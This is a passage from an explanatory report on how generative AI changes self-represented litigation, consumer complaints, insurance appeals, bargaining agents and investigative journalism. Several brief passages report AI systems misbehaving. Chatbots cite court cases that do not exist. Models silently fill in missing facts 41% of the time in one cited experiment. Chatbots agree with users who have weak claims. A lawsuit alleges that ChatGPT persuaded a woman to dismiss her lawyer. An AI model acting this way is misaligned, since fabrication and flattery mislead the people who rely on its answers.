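If AI let many more people write weak complaints, judges should be dismissing a larger share of complaints. Shah and Levy found little sign of this. The mix of outcomes 180 days after filing was nearly the same for old and new cases.

Cohen-Sasson scored 12,842 complaints filed by people without lawyers on three features of AI text: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse and a varied vocabulary. The complaints came from civil rights cases and a mixed category of other cases under federal statutes. He flagged complaints with high scores as looking AI-written, and focused his comparison on complaints written without a court form. Among closed cases filed since ChatGPT's release, judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others. Of the flagged cases, 47.8% ended before the defendant answered, compared with 39.0% of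 the others.

The flagged complaints looked more professional, with about six legal citations per thousand words compared with 4.4 in the others. But a federal complaint survives mainly by stating facts that make the claim plausible, and citations can't replace those facts. Cohen-Sasson also told Law360 that AI has removed two filters. The work of drafting a complaint used to deter people with weak claims, and a lawyer might have warned them, whereas a chatbot tends to agree with its user.

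Timing may explain part of the dismissal gap. AI-flagged complaints became more common each year, so they are newer on average. A new case that has already closed is likely to be one a judge dismissed quickly, because trials and settlements take longer. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that recent cases are incomplete. Shah and Levy followed every case for the same 180 days and found that dismissals rose only about three points, so his gap of 7.5 points probably overstates the harm. The detector is also imprecise, since it gave high scores to some complaints written before ChatGPT existed.

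His win rates are even less certain, because only 47 flagged cases ended in a clear judgment. Plaintiffs won three of them (6.4%), compared with 8.4% of the unflagged cases that ended that way. These rates are higher than Shah and Levy's because he leaves out cases that settled or that a judge dismissed.

Zhang and colleagues use a simple model to show how AI can bring more people to court without making them more likely to win. A person with a claim can hire a lawyer, represent herself or give up. She chooses whichever has the highest expected value, meaning her chance of winning times the size of the claim, minus the cost. She represents herself when the value of the claim, v, falls in this range:

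d / S ≤ v ≤ (L − d) / (W − S)

Here d is the cost of drafting the documents herself, including her time, L is the lawyer's fee, and S and W are her chances of winning alone and with a lawyer. Suppose a lawyer costs $30,000 and would win half the time, while she would win 10% of the time alone and drafting would cost her $4,000. She then represents herself for claims between $40,000 and $65,000, drops smaller ones and hires a lawyer for larger ones. If AI cuts the drafting cost to $1,000, she represents herself for claims between $10,000 and $72,500.

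Someone with a $20,000 claim now sues instead of giving up, which raises her chance of winning from zero to 10%. Someone with a $70,000 claim now drops her lawyer, and her chance of winning falls from 50% to 10%. She still expects to end up slightly better off because she saves the lawyer's fee. But if she overestimates her chances, perhaps because a chatbot encouraged her, dropping the lawyer is a costly mistake. James Tyminski, a defence lawyer, described a similar case to Law360. A woman suing his firm's client filed five or six very long complaints that he believes AI helped to write, and the court threw out her case. He thinks she would have recovered something with a lawyer.

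Most of the new plaintiffs seem to resemble the person with the small claim, and people don't seem to be abandoning lawyers in large numbers. Cohen-Sasson found that the number of cases with lawyers fell by only about 3%, and that 79% of flagged complaints came from people who hadn't appeared in his data before, compared with 70% of other complaints. Zhang and colleagues found that household spending on legal services in 2025, adjusted for inflation, was 12% above its earlier trend.

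Even if the odds of success stay the same, more cases produce more successes. Settlements in self-represented cases within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900, while dismissals rose from about 1,200 to over 2,500, or roughly five extra dismissals for every two extra settlements. Court records don't show how much the plaintiffs received, and a settlement can range from full compensation to a token payment. Cohen-Sasson also points out that some people value being heard even if they lose. But a lawsuit checks a company by making it pay or change its conduct, and so far the gain in access to drafting is much clearer than any gain in remedies.

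### Why judges are the bottleneck

Federal courts can't turn cases away when they are overloaded, and only Congress can create more judgeships, which it last did comprehensively in 1990. Judges must also read complaints from people without lawyers generously, looking for a valid claim despite the mistakes, which takes longer than reading a lawyer's complaint.

The docket is the court's running list of everything that happens in a case, including motions, replies, orders and hearings. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were producing 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI, because there were nearly twice as many cases and each had, on average, 38% more entries.

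Cases with lawyers also grew longer, from 18.2 entries to 22.5. Of every 100 cases before AI, 11 were self-represented and 89 weren't, and together they produced about 1,800 entries in their first 180 days. If the number of cases with lawyers stayed level, as Shah and Levy found over the long run, the same courts would now have about 20 self-represented cases and 89 others, with about 2,460 entries, or 36% more. More than half of the increase would come from the cases with lawyers, because there are far more of them.

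If the same number of judges worked the same hours, each entry would get about a quarter less of a judge's time. Yet cases take no longer than before. Judges and their clerks may have had spare time, may be working longer hours, or may be reading less carefully. Shah and Levy plan to investigate. If judges are reading less carefully, people with a good claim buried in a long story are most at risk. When Patrick Schiltz, a federal judge in Minnesota, dismissed one such lawsuit, he wrote that a litigant can't hand over hundreds of pages and expect the court to sift through them.

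A court like Schiltz's has a low exponent in the contest formulas, because extra pages do little for whoever files them. That protects a poor litigant from a rich opponent's paperwork, but it also means she gains little from her own new ability to write more.

Judges could use AI too. Shah and Levy say that guidance from the Judicial Conference, the policy-making body of the federal courts, forbids federal judges from drafting opinions with AI, and they suggest relaxing the rule. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) describes a looser practice, in which any judge can consult an AI while writing an opinion and may not have to disclose it. A Colombian judge openly consulted one in 2023. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, began asking AI for second opinions on the ordinary meaning of words in statutes, and in 2025 an appeals court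 in Washington, D.C. used ChatGPT to help decide what counts as common knowledge.

None of those uses would shorten the queue of cases. To do that, AI would have to summarise filings, check citations or sort cases, and courts have good reasons to adopt it slowly for such work. Cohen-Sasson lists purchasing rules, ethical standards and doubts about reliability, none of which delays a plaintiff who uses ChatGPT. Schneier and Sanders accept judges choosing their own tools but worry about one company's product becoming dominant throughout the judiciary, and that company would often be a defendant.

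### The other side of the courtroom

Plaintiffs who represent themselves with the help of AI have raised legal costs for the companies they sue. In *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026), Kristin White, who defends employers, says these cases cost 10% to 15% more than a typical employment claim. The plaintiffs file more motions, demand larger settlements and fight harder over documents. Minh Vu, who defends companies in disability cases, has received replies to her filings within an hour. Both lawyers are paid by defendants and neither offers data, but their accounts are consistent with the longer dockets that Shah and Levy measured.

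Galanter foresaw that a convincing threat to fight to the end can be worth money to a one-shotter, someone who rarely goes to court. She doesn't expect to deal with the company again, so she has no need to be reasonable. A lawyer working for a share of the winnings wouldn't file a tenth motion in a weak case, but a plaintiff with a chatbot can file it almost for free.

A person using AI can impose legal costs on a company, but she can't easily use them to get a settlement. Suppose a company expects to spend $112,000 fighting a $60,000 claim that has a 2% chance of success. The claim's expected value is $1,200, but the company would save about $93,000 by settling for $20,000. If five more people then brought the same claim and got the same payment, the extra payments would exceed what the company saved. A company that is sued often may therefore refuse to settle even when settling would be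 cheaper in the case at hand. Consistent with this, the share of cases that settle has risen by only about three percentage points.

Companies' lawyers haven't become cheaper. Revenue at the 100 largest American law firms grew by 13% in 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues, while billable hours at the 50 firms with data were almost flat. Rates rose by about 9%. Among 41 large firms, those with lower revenue per lawyer reported using AI more thoroughly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that cheaper firms are using AI to win price-sensitive work, leaving the most expensive firms with clients who will pay almost anything. The figures are consistent with that explanation but don't establish it, because the trend predates generative AI. Companies can still move routine disputes to cheaper firms that use AI, which helps them more than it helps people who can't afford either kind of firm.

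A lawyer also gets more out of the same model than a layperson. In October 2026 the leading system fully completed only about a quarter of the tasks in a test of realistic legal work, up from about 7% in May. In a separate run of the test, the best standard model met about 83% of individual requirements. Both results can be true because a model that meets each requirement 83% of the time will meet all the requirements of an eight-requirement task only about 22% of the time. A lawyer can find and fix what the model missed, but a tenant probably can't.

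Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that scores on tests of legal AI are an upper limit on how well it works for people without lawyers. Experts generally prepare the test questions, removing irrelevant facts and putting the relevant ones in order. Real litigants leave out facts, bury the important ones and start from popular myths about the law. In one experiment they cite, models filled in missing information without disclosing it 41% of the time. Lou and Shin warn that training models to reason better can make them less likely to answer "I don't know", so the gap between lawyers and everyone else could widen as scores improve.

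That prediction is untested on real lawsuits, and better design could make it less likely to hold. A chatbot that interviewed the tenant before answering, as a lawyer would, could recover many of the missing facts, though it would still depend on her to mention the ones that hurt her case.

### Legal aid

Legal-aid organisations provide lawyers for people who can't pay. Chien and Kim (2025), in *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, gave 91 legal-aid workers up to two months of access to paid AI tools. They also gave a randomly chosen group extra help, including office hours and examples from colleagues. Participants mostly used AI for lower-risk work such as summaries, first drafts and translation, and 90% said it made them more productive.

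The gains may have been modest. According to Law360's *Study Sees Promise For Gen AI Tools In Closing Justice Gap*, only a quarter of participants reported a "medium to high" increase. These are participants' own estimates, which may be too high or too low, and the tools included ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3, which are far weaker than the models of 2026. The randomised part of the study is more reliable. People who received the extra help had significantly better results across a range of measures. Women were much less likely than men to use or value the tools at the start of the trial, but this difference had disappeared by the end. A legal-aid office that buys subscriptions without training may therefore get much less from them.

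Legal-aid workers seem keen to use AI. Everlaw's *Access to Justice AI landscape* reports that 74% already use it. In a separate survey, 37% of legal professionals said they actively used generative AI. Everlaw sells software to lawyers, and the two surveys used different questions, so the real difference could be smaller.

Making legal-aid lawyers more productive can't meet the need by itself. Chien and Kim say that 90% of low-income Americans lack adequate legal help. If legal-aid lawyers now serve the other 10%, doubling every lawyer's output would still leave 80% without help. Chien and Kim think that chatbots designed and supervised by legal-aid lawyers could reach many more people than lawyers working faster. A lawyer would then decide once which questions the chatbot should ask, instead of repeating the work that Lou and Shin describe for every client.

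### Invented citations and limits on chatbots

Chatbots sometimes cite court cases that don't exist. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of rulings in which a court found that someone had misused AI. It recorded 52 such decisions in February 2026, up from two in February 2025, according to Strom. Between the second half of 2023 and March 2026, at least 24 self-represented litigants in the United States received fines or similar penalties, more than half of them since December 2025. Charlotin says that invented citations are often only one reason for a penalty, and that many of these litigants were also filing abusive lawsuits.

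The largest penalty in the database was more than $66,000, against a man who has been suing an internet registry for the rights to addresses such as "a.com". The registry's lawyers had asked for more than $210,000 for time spent looking up fake cases and answering repetitive motions. The man appealed with a 456-page brief that included at least two motions the judge had already criticised for invented citations. The fine may not deter him if he doesn't expect to pay it or doesn't mind paying.

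Lawyers also file invented citations. Lou and Shin note that prominent law firms were still doing so in April 2026, and Strom mentions a federal prosecutor in North Carolina who said he was resigning over a brief with made-up quotations. Checking citations costs a law firm little, and failing to check can badly damage its reputation, but a person without a lawyer may not know where to check.

Others want to restrict the chatbots themselves. In March 2026, legislators in New York were considering a bill that would ban AI tools from giving legal advice and let people sue the owners of any that did. That month an insurer sued OpenAI for practising law without a licence. It alleged that ChatGPT had persuaded a woman to dismiss her lawyer and reopen a disability claim she had already settled.

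Such rules would protect some people from bad advice. But a company's lawyers could keep using AI because they are licensed to give advice, while the company's opponents would lose the tool that lets them sue without a lawyer. Cohen-Sasson adds that a ban on litigants' use of AI would be hard to monitor and could block people with good claims. Chien and Kim prefer a voluntary seal of approval for legal-aid chatbots that meet a standard.

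The insurer's lawsuit is also an example of what Galanter called playing for rules. One disability settlement matters little to an insurer, but a ruling against ChatGPT could affect every claimant who might ask it for advice. OpenAI has just as much reason to want a ruling in its favour. Both are repeat players, and if either expected to lose, it could settle before the court decided whether a chatbot may give legal advice.

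## Consumers who complain, appeal and bargain

Most people who have a dispute with a bank or an insurer never go to court. They write to the company and, if that fails, to a public body that handles complaints. Complaining is usually free, and the letter is most of what the customer contributes. A chatbot that writes good letters should therefore help more with a complaint than with a lawsuit, which takes more than a good first document.

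### Complaints about financial companies

American consumers can complain to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces consumer-finance law. The CFPB passes the complaint to the company, which has 15 days to answer, or 60 if it needs longer. The company can pay the customer, give other relief such as correcting a credit record or stopping a debt collector's calls, or explain why it won't do anything. The company therefore decides the outcome itself, though it knows that the CFPB will see its answer.

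In *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026), Shin, Kim and Shin studied 1,134,512 of these complaints, filed between March 2015 and March 2024. They labelled a complaint likely AI-written only if a commercial detector put the probability at 99% or higher. Almost no complaints met that standard before ChatGPT's release, but 9.8% did by March 2024. After the release, companies gave relief in 49.3% of the likely AI-written complaints and 39.9% of the likely human ones.

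That gap doesn't show that AI caused the extra successes, because people who turn to ChatGPT may be more persistent or have different complaints. To get around this, Shin and colleagues used instrumental variables, a method that relies on something that makes people more likely to use AI but has no other effect on the company's decision. They chose two features of the complainant's postal area, measured before ChatGPT existed: the share of households with internet access and the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home. People in areas where either share was high were more likely to use AI.

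An example with invented numbers shows how this isolates the effect. Suppose 10% of complainants use AI in well-connected areas and 4% in poorly connected ones, and the areas are otherwise alike. If companies give relief to 40.4% of complainants in the well-connected areas and 40.0% in the others, six extra AI users per hundred complainants correspond to 0.4 extra successes. Using AI then raises a person's chance of success by 0.4/6, or about 7 percentage points. Shin and colleagues also adjusted for income, education, state, month and the content of the complaint, and estimated the gain at 6.9 points, plus or minus two points.

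The method fails if the areas differ in some other way that affects companies' decisions. To check for this, Shin and colleagues looked at 624,588 complaints from before ChatGPT and found no sign that either feature predicted relief. They also found that people who used AI would, on average, have been less likely than others to get relief without it, so they call the technology an "equalizer".

Three experiments with 1,010 people tested whether better presentation alone could produce such a gain. ChatGPT edited real complaints to make them clearer, more coherent or more professional while keeping the facts. Participants imagined handling complaints for a company and rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to offer money. Edited complaints scored about 0.3 points higher, and the gain was the same among people who had worked in finance. The gain was 0.17 points in an experiment that kept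 edited and unedited complaints the same length. In a pilot study, complaints that had won money scored 0.53 points higher than complaints that hadn't, so the gain from editing was about a third to three-fifths of that difference.

However, the participants weren't spending an employer's money, and complainants rarely get money. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), companies paid something in fewer than 1% of cases in 2025 and gave non-monetary relief in 37%. The payments came to about $105 million, or $16 per complaint. The CFPB has said that companies defined non-monetary relief differently. The 6.9 points therefore probably reflect changes such as corrected credit records more than refunds, and they depend on how companies labelled their own answers.

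### If everyone uses AI

The complaints in the study date from a time when fewer than one in ten were likely AI-written. Research on job applications suggests what may go wrong as that share grows. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied an online labour platform that gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. The letters became better tailored to each job, but the correlation between tailoring and employer replies fell by 52%, and employers gave more weight to workers' past jobs. Galdin (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from a large freelance platform to simulate a market in which employers can learn nothing about ability from written applications. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

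Unlike job applicants, customers who complain aren't competing with each other, since a bank that owes money to 1,000 of them can pay them all. The gain from AI can therefore last when everyone uses it, if it comes from helping complaint handlers understand what went wrong. But if AI helps because a polished letter suggests a customer who will make trouble, handlers will learn to ignore the polish, as employers did. The experiments can't settle which explanation is right, because they show that the same facts did better in a tidier letter, but not whether handlers got better at picking out the customers who deserved money.

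Companies may also use AI to read complaints. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) tested whether a complaint's writing style would then affect the remedy. He had two AI models rewrite 1,000 real CFPB complaints in 36 styles that suggested writers of different ages, education levels, social classes and home areas, with instructions to keep every fact. Three AI systems then decided whether each version deserved money, some other remedy or nothing. Versions that sounded older, better educated or richer did slightly better, but style never changed how often complaints got money by more than half a percentage point. Changing the facts, such as by adding a documented error by the bank, had at least 49 times as much effect.

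Customers of a company that used such systems would therefore gain little from style and a lot from evidence. But AI wrote all 36 versions, and a real complaint can be far more confused than any of them. A chatbot could still help a customer who would otherwise leave out the payment date or the name of the person who promised a refund.

Priest also found that the decisions depended partly on chance. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. With OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, 23% of complaints got money when written in some styles but not in others. A customer who could file the same complaint repeatedly in new words would have another chance at getting money each time, and a chatbot can reword the complaint for free. Some of the inconsistency may come from the rewriting, since one independent AI auditor flagged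 3.3% of the rewrites as changing a material fact and another flagged 11.7%.

A company or regulator could remove the effect of style by having AI put every complaint into the same plain form before anyone decides it. That would help people who don't use chatbots. In Priest's test, this rewriting cut the advantage of educated-sounding writers by 94% in GPT-4o-mini's decisions. But it reversed two of the differences in another system, so that younger-sounding and less educated writers did better. It also didn't make individual decisions more consistent. Shin and colleagues suggest building AI writing help into the CFPB's own form, and checking whether companies treat complaints with similar facts alike.

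### Long letters and copied letters

Consumers' use of AI can both help and burden the bodies that settle complaints. In Britain, the Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between financial firms and their customers. Its chief operating officer, Marc Harris (2026), writes in *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints* that AI can make a significant difference to people with language difficulties or neurodevelopmental conditions, and that clear letters help his staff get to the point faster. But he says other letters are needlessly long or cite invented laws and past decisions, which staff have to check. In a small sample, up to a third of replies to the service's first assessments seemed to rely heavily on AI.

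The worst examples came from claims-management companies and lawyers, who may charge the customer significant fees. Some answered a six-page provisional decision with more than 200 pages full of errors, which would take over three hours to read at a minute a page. Harris adds that firms are seeing similar letters but that this is "not yet a major operational issue for the sector". He gives no figures for how much time the service loses or how often AI changes who wins.

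Several other complaint bodies report sharp rises in volume:

- The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reports that the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, finds that chatbots are sending more people to her.
- According to Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia’s financial complaints system*, the Australian Financial Complaints Authority gets AI-written complaints with legal arguments that don't apply in Australia.
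- A British property ombudsman finds real evidence harder to spot among repetitive material but won't make consumers declare that they used AI, according to The Negotiator's *Consumers won’t have to declare use of AI, rules Ombudsman*.

| Complaint body | Period | Complaints | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFPB, United States | 2025 | 6.6 million | +108% |
| European Ombudsman | 2025 | nearly 3,500 | +54% |
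| Property ombudsman, Britain | year to date | not stated | over +50% |
| Financial Complaints Authority, Australia | first quarter of 2026 | over 30,000 | +23% |
| Financial Ombudsman Service, Britain | last quarter of 2025 | 47,300 | −31% |

The European Ombudsman's office seems to be a bottleneck. It opened 492 inquiries in 2025, up 19%, while complaints rose by 54%. That was about one inquiry for every seven complaints, compared with one for every five or six the year before. Some of the new complaints may have been outside the office's powers, in which case the people who made them lost only the time they spent complaining.

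The fall in complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service shows that a small charge on professional representatives can offset the effect of AI making complaints easier to write. Since April 2025, these representatives have paid £250 for each case after their first ten in a year, according to City AM's *Banks ombudsman complaints slump after Treasury overhaul*, which attributes the fall to this and other rule changes. Consumers who write their own complaints, with or without a chatbot, don't pay the charge.

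The surge in complaints to the CFPB is much larger, and AI explains only part of it. Complaints rose from about 352,000 in 2019 to 994,000 in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and reached 6.6 million in 2025. About 88% of the 2025 complaints concerned credit reports. The CFPB blames language models and AI agents for helping people "flood the system with duplicative and spurious submissions", but it gives no count of AI-written complaints. It also blames credit-repair firms, which charge people to get bad entries removed from their credit reports, and influencers who urge their followers to complain.

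The official figures on misuse come from the companies that consumers complain about. In 2025 these companies sent back about 302,000 complaints as duplicates and 470,000 as suspected fraud. One credit bureau applied more than 90% of the suspected-fraud labels. Either it receives nearly all the fraudulent complaints or it uses the label much more readily than its rivals.

The fraud consultant Frank McKenna went further in *How the CFPB Complaint Database Was Overrun by Credit Washers* (2026), comparing the text of all 3.8 million complaints that the CFPB has published in consumers' own words. He reports that 43% are exact copies of at least one other. He wrote the report with an AI model, and nobody appears to have checked it independently. The 43% also overstates how much people copy from each other, because the CFPB's form lets a person send one complaint to several companies at once and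 counts each one separately. An honest customer who writes to all three big credit bureaus therefore creates three identical complaints. McKenna's stricter measure counts only letters that turned up in at least three states on at least three dates, and those still make up 39% of the longer complaints.

Most of this copying needed no AI. The most common letter circulates in TikTok videos, and online sellers offer it for $5 to $15. Some people did use AI, since 103 complaints still begin with a chatbot's reply to its user. Software also reworded one identity-theft letter in more than 9,000 ways. Such rewording makes copies harder to recognise, as it does with letters to legislators.

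According to McKenna, 45.8% of copied letters won non-monetary relief, compared with 20.6% of other complaints, and he concludes that the strategy works. Part of that gap arises because the copied letters mostly went to companies that grant such relief more often. About 90% of them went to the three big credit bureaus, compared with 40% of the other complaints. In 2025, credit-reporting companies granted non-monetary relief in 40% of cases, compared with 5% for bank accounts.

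The trade in copied letters also casts some doubt on the 6.9 points. McKenna finds it concentrated in the Houston, Dallas, Atlanta, South Florida and El Paso areas, several of which have many residents who speak Spanish at home. Credit-repair firms there may have started writing with AI in 2023 and also known which demands the bureaus act on. The results of that knowledge would then look like an effect of AI. A test on complaints from before ChatGPT can't rule this out, although the adjustment for each letter's content should remove some of the bias.

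The flood also makes complaints less useful for showing a regulator where the trouble is. The CFPB says it can no longer rely on the database to reflect what consumers experience. In response, it now requires people who open an account to verify an email address and a mobile phone number, and anyone with a credit-report problem to dispute it with the credit bureau first. The consumer advocates at NCLC (2026) object that the warnings introduced in February 2026 appear before complaints about any financial product, and that they followed requests from the industry.

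The CFPB is also considering letting the credit bureaus return complaints from people who skipped the first dispute. The effect would depend on whose records the CFPB accepts. In its *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), about 90% of complainants said they had already disputed the error with the bureau. Equifax confirmed this in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%, while Experian confirmed it at least as often as consumers claimed it. If Equifax could rely on its own records, it might return most of the complaints it receives. The bureaus also send bulk replies, and the same report found some that a bureau had used, almost word for word, more than 1,000 times. By mid-2025, all three bureaus were taking over 50 days on average to answer.

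### Appeals against health insurers

Americans with private health insurance often need the insurer's approval before a treatment, called prior authorization. The insurer's staff compare the doctor's request with the plan's rules and decide whether to pay. AI is well suited to this work. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of large insurers by an association of state insurance regulators. In the survey, 37% said they used AI for prior authorization and 44% for deciding claims after treatment. Fewer than a quarter of the insurers tell doctors when they have used AI.

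AI could help patients here without a dispute. Insurers approve most requests, so software could approve the clearly valid ones immediately and leave staff more time for the rest. It could also help doctors' offices send complete paperwork the first time, preventing refusals over missing forms.

But cheaper reviews also let an insurer review more. Suppose a review costs the insurer $40 and one in ten leads to a refusal. Reviewing then saves money only on treatments that cost more than $400. If AI cuts the cost of a review to $4, that threshold falls to $40, and patients who never needed approval before will get refusals. These numbers are invented, but Mello and colleagues report the same fear, that cheap reviews could "supercharge a flawed process".

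Many health plans must have a medical professional review each refusal. Mello and colleagues doubt that this always protects patients, because the reviewer may be reading an AI-written summary that suggests the answer. An AI system trained on an insurer's past decisions can also repeat the mistakes in them. Mello and colleagues want insurers to attest that a person has reviewed each complex request without an AI summary that recommends refusal.

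Very few patients appeal denied claims. *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims*, a PBS report by Rogin, Mufson and Immell, says under 1% did so in 2023 on plans bought under the Affordable Care Act. It also says insurers denied claims from 73 million people that year, but that figure is probably the number of claims, since far fewer people have such plans. Those who do appeal often win. In Medicare Advantage, the private plans for older Americans, insurers at least partly reversed about 82% of the prior-authorization refusals that patients or doctors appealed in 2023.

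The table applies these rates to 10,000 refusals of $1,000 each. It mixes figures from two kinds of plan, and the rows after the first are invented.

| Share who appeal | Share of appeals that succeed | Refusals reversed | What the insurer keeps per $1,000 refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 82 | $992 |
| 1% | 100% | 100 | $990 |
| 2% | 82% | 164 | $984 |
| 10% | 82% | 820 | $918 |
| 10% | 40% | 400 | $960 |

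Perfect letters from the patients who already appeal would reverse only 18 more refusals. If AI brought in ten times as many appeals, far more patients would get their treatment paid for, even if the new cases were weaker and only 40% of all appeals succeeded. An AI tool can help patients most by persuading more of them to appeal, which it can do by explaining the refusal and doing the paperwork.

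Even so, appeals alone don't deter wrongful refusals. An insurer that loses an appeal usually pays only what it would have paid anyway, so it loses no more than it gained by refusing. By the deterrence rule near the start, refusing is then profitable unless nearly every wrongly refused patient appeals and wins. Insurers might be discouraged by the cost of handling appeals, which AI lowers for them too, or by an extra penalty from a regulator or court.

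Companies now sell patients AI help with appeals. Law professor Jennifer Oliva told PBS that the software typically costs $40 or $50, asks for the relevant documents and writes the appeal. *AI vs. AI* (Vollers, 2025) describes Sheer Health, whose app uses AI and staff to explain bills for free. The company charges to take on a denied claim. Neither report gives a success rate for AI-written appeals. Oliva says the tools seem to have gone well for the people in published accounts, but satisfied customers are more likely to appear in them. Mello and colleagues say evidence on how well AI works on either side remains scarce.

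The complaints study gives some reason to expect that a clearer letter will help. But a refusal often depends on a missing test result or on whether the patient tried a cheaper drug first, and the proof of that is in the doctor's files. Doctors' offices also deal with the same insurers every week and get paid when an appeal succeeds. Tools that show them which refusals are most likely to be overturned on appeal may therefore help patients more than an app patients use on their own. However, tools that learn from insurers' past behaviour may advise against appealing exactly where an insurer has been stubborn.

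Oliva worries that insurers could search their claims data for patients who are expensive and unlikely to appeal, or who might die before the appeal ends. She doesn't claim to have shown that any insurer does this. If one did, more appeals from some patients wouldn't help the others, because the insurer would know whom it could safely refuse. Cheap appeal tools would make those patients harder to identify, since not having appealed before would no longer reliably predict whether a patient will appeal.

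### Agents that buy and bargain

The next step is for AI to act for customers as well as write for them. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (2026), a review for Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, expects consumers and firms to delegate more financial decisions to AI systems, which will start and carry out transactions within agreed limits. A customer's agent might then move her savings to a better account or negotiate a price with a seller's agent.

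Bargaining is a direct contest, so a better model on one side can cost the other side money. Suppose a dealer would sell a used car for as little as $8,000 and a buyer would pay as much as $10,000. If their agents are equally good and split the difference, the price is $9,000. If the dealer's agent is twice as effective and the ratio formula holds, the dealer gets two-thirds of the $2,000 and the price is about $9,330. The buyer would gladly have paid $20 for a better agent to avoid losing that $330. The cheapest open-weight models lag the best models by some months, but she can afford the best one for a single car purchase.

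A consumer has less reason to bother with small purchases. If only $2 is at stake, having the weaker agent costs her 33 cents. A retailer that makes a million such sales gains about $333,000 from having the stronger one, so it can pay for the best model and for staff to tune it. Galanter's repeat players have the same advantage of scale in court.

A buyer's agent can also get a good price by asking more sellers. If a second dealer would sell the same car for $8,200, the agent can use that offer to bargain with the first, and the price should fall to about $8,200 however well the dealers' agents argue. Software can ask fifty dealers as easily as two. For ordinary shopping, this may help consumers more than skill at bargaining, but it works only if sellers give the agent access.

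A website can block automated visitors, perhaps to keep out criminals who use them, or perhaps because a customer's AI agent doesn't look at advertisements or buy on impulse. If a large marketplace shut out its customers' agents and offered its own, customers would be bargaining through software that the seller's side controls. That software could work exactly as intended and still not serve the customer, as Edelman and colleagues argue about social platforms.

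Complaint systems already have rules about who may act for a consumer. American consumer-finance law defines a consumer as an individual or "an agent, trustee, or representative" acting for one. Congress passed that definition in 2010 with people rather than software in mind. The CFPB requires third parties to disclose their involvement, and in 2025 companies returned about 63,000 complaints because an unauthorized third party had submitted or taken part in them. One credit bureau returned more than 60% of those. Depending on how a company applies it, a rule meant to stop credit-repair firms could also stop a customer's own AI agent.

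A customer whose agent makes a bad decision may also have nowhere to complain. Harris warns that people who take financial advice from an unregulated AI platform probably cannot rely on the Financial Ombudsman Service if the advice is wrong. Customers who use a bank's own adviser keep that protection because the adviser is regulated.

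## Journalists and watchdog groups

A customer who has lost a dispute with her bank and has nowhere left to complain can still call a reporter. Journalists can't order a refund, but they can find out whether the bank did the same to thousands of others. To do that, they have to obtain records, search them and verify what they find. For the story to have an effect, they then have to publish it, enough people have to read it, and somebody with power has to act on it.

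### AI in prize-winning investigations

The Pulitzer Prizes, the best-known awards in American journalism, have required entrants to disclose their use of AI since 2024. In 2026, a record five winners and three finalists disclosed using it, according to The Decoder's *This year's Pulitzer Prizes saw a record number of winners*.

The Associated Press won the international reporting prize for an investigation of mass surveillance in China and the American companies that contributed to it. The project took three years and drew on thousands of pages of documents and many interviews, according to Peltz (2026). Reporters used a language model to search tens of thousands of leaked documents. If there were 30,000 and each took five minutes to read, one reporter would have needed 2,500 hours, or about a year and a half. Few newsrooms would pay for that, so without the model the reporters would probably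 have searched for keywords and read a sample. AI let them search more, but somebody still had to leak the documents, and reporters had to confirm that they were genuine and persuade people to talk.

The effect of a model's mistakes depends on when people check its work. If the Associated Press's model overlooked a document, the reporters may never have known. The Minnesota Star Tribune, which won the 2026 Pulitzer for breaking news, had ChatGPT translate a shooter's diary written in imitation Cyrillic and then had language experts check the translation. The New York Times classified the Securities and Exchange Commission's cryptocurrency cases by hand and then checked the result with OpenAI's GPT-5. An error by GPT-5 could waste the reporters' time but could get into the newspaper only if they accepted it.

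Prizes are a biased sample of newsroom AI projects, because a newsroom has no story to enter when a chatbot gives it a false lead. In a survey of 280 news executives in 51 countries and territories, 44% called the results of their newsroom AI projects "promising" and 42% called them "limited", according to the Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026).

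### Watching a legislature

Some newsrooms and charities use AI to monitor an institution all the time instead of investigating one story. CalMatters, a non-profit newsroom that covers California politics, launched a database called Digital Democracy in April 2024. It holds every vote, bill and political donation in the state legislature and every word spoken in its public hearings. Reporters used it to review more than a million votes and found that Democrats voted "no" less than 1% of the time, according to CalMatters (2024). Lawmakers often kill a bill quietly by abstaining instead.

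Counting votes doesn't require AI once the records are in one place. AI helps more with transcribing hearings and with "tip sheets" that flag unusual votes and possible conflicts of interest. In the National Press Foundation's *How CalMatters Uses AI to Keep Officials Accountable in State Politics*, CalMatters reporter Ryan Sabalow says journalists still need sources and an understanding of what happened behind the scenes. A tip sheet can show that a senator abstained after receiving a donation, but she may have abstained for another reason.

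In 2025 Sabalow used the database for articles on hundreds of millions of dollars for questionable local projects, lawmakers who cut off public testimony, and a lawmaker who had misled voters about his police career for decades. Other newsrooms use it too. CBS News' *Digital Democracy* lists a story about a bill that would have restricted sales of anti-ageing skin care to minors but died without a vote.

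Publishing these findings hasn't always changed lawmakers' behavior. According to The Almanac, a follow-up found that lawmakers were still doing what an award-winning investigation had exposed a year earlier. AI can find an abstention in seconds, but the lawmakers who abstain also write the legislature's voting rules.

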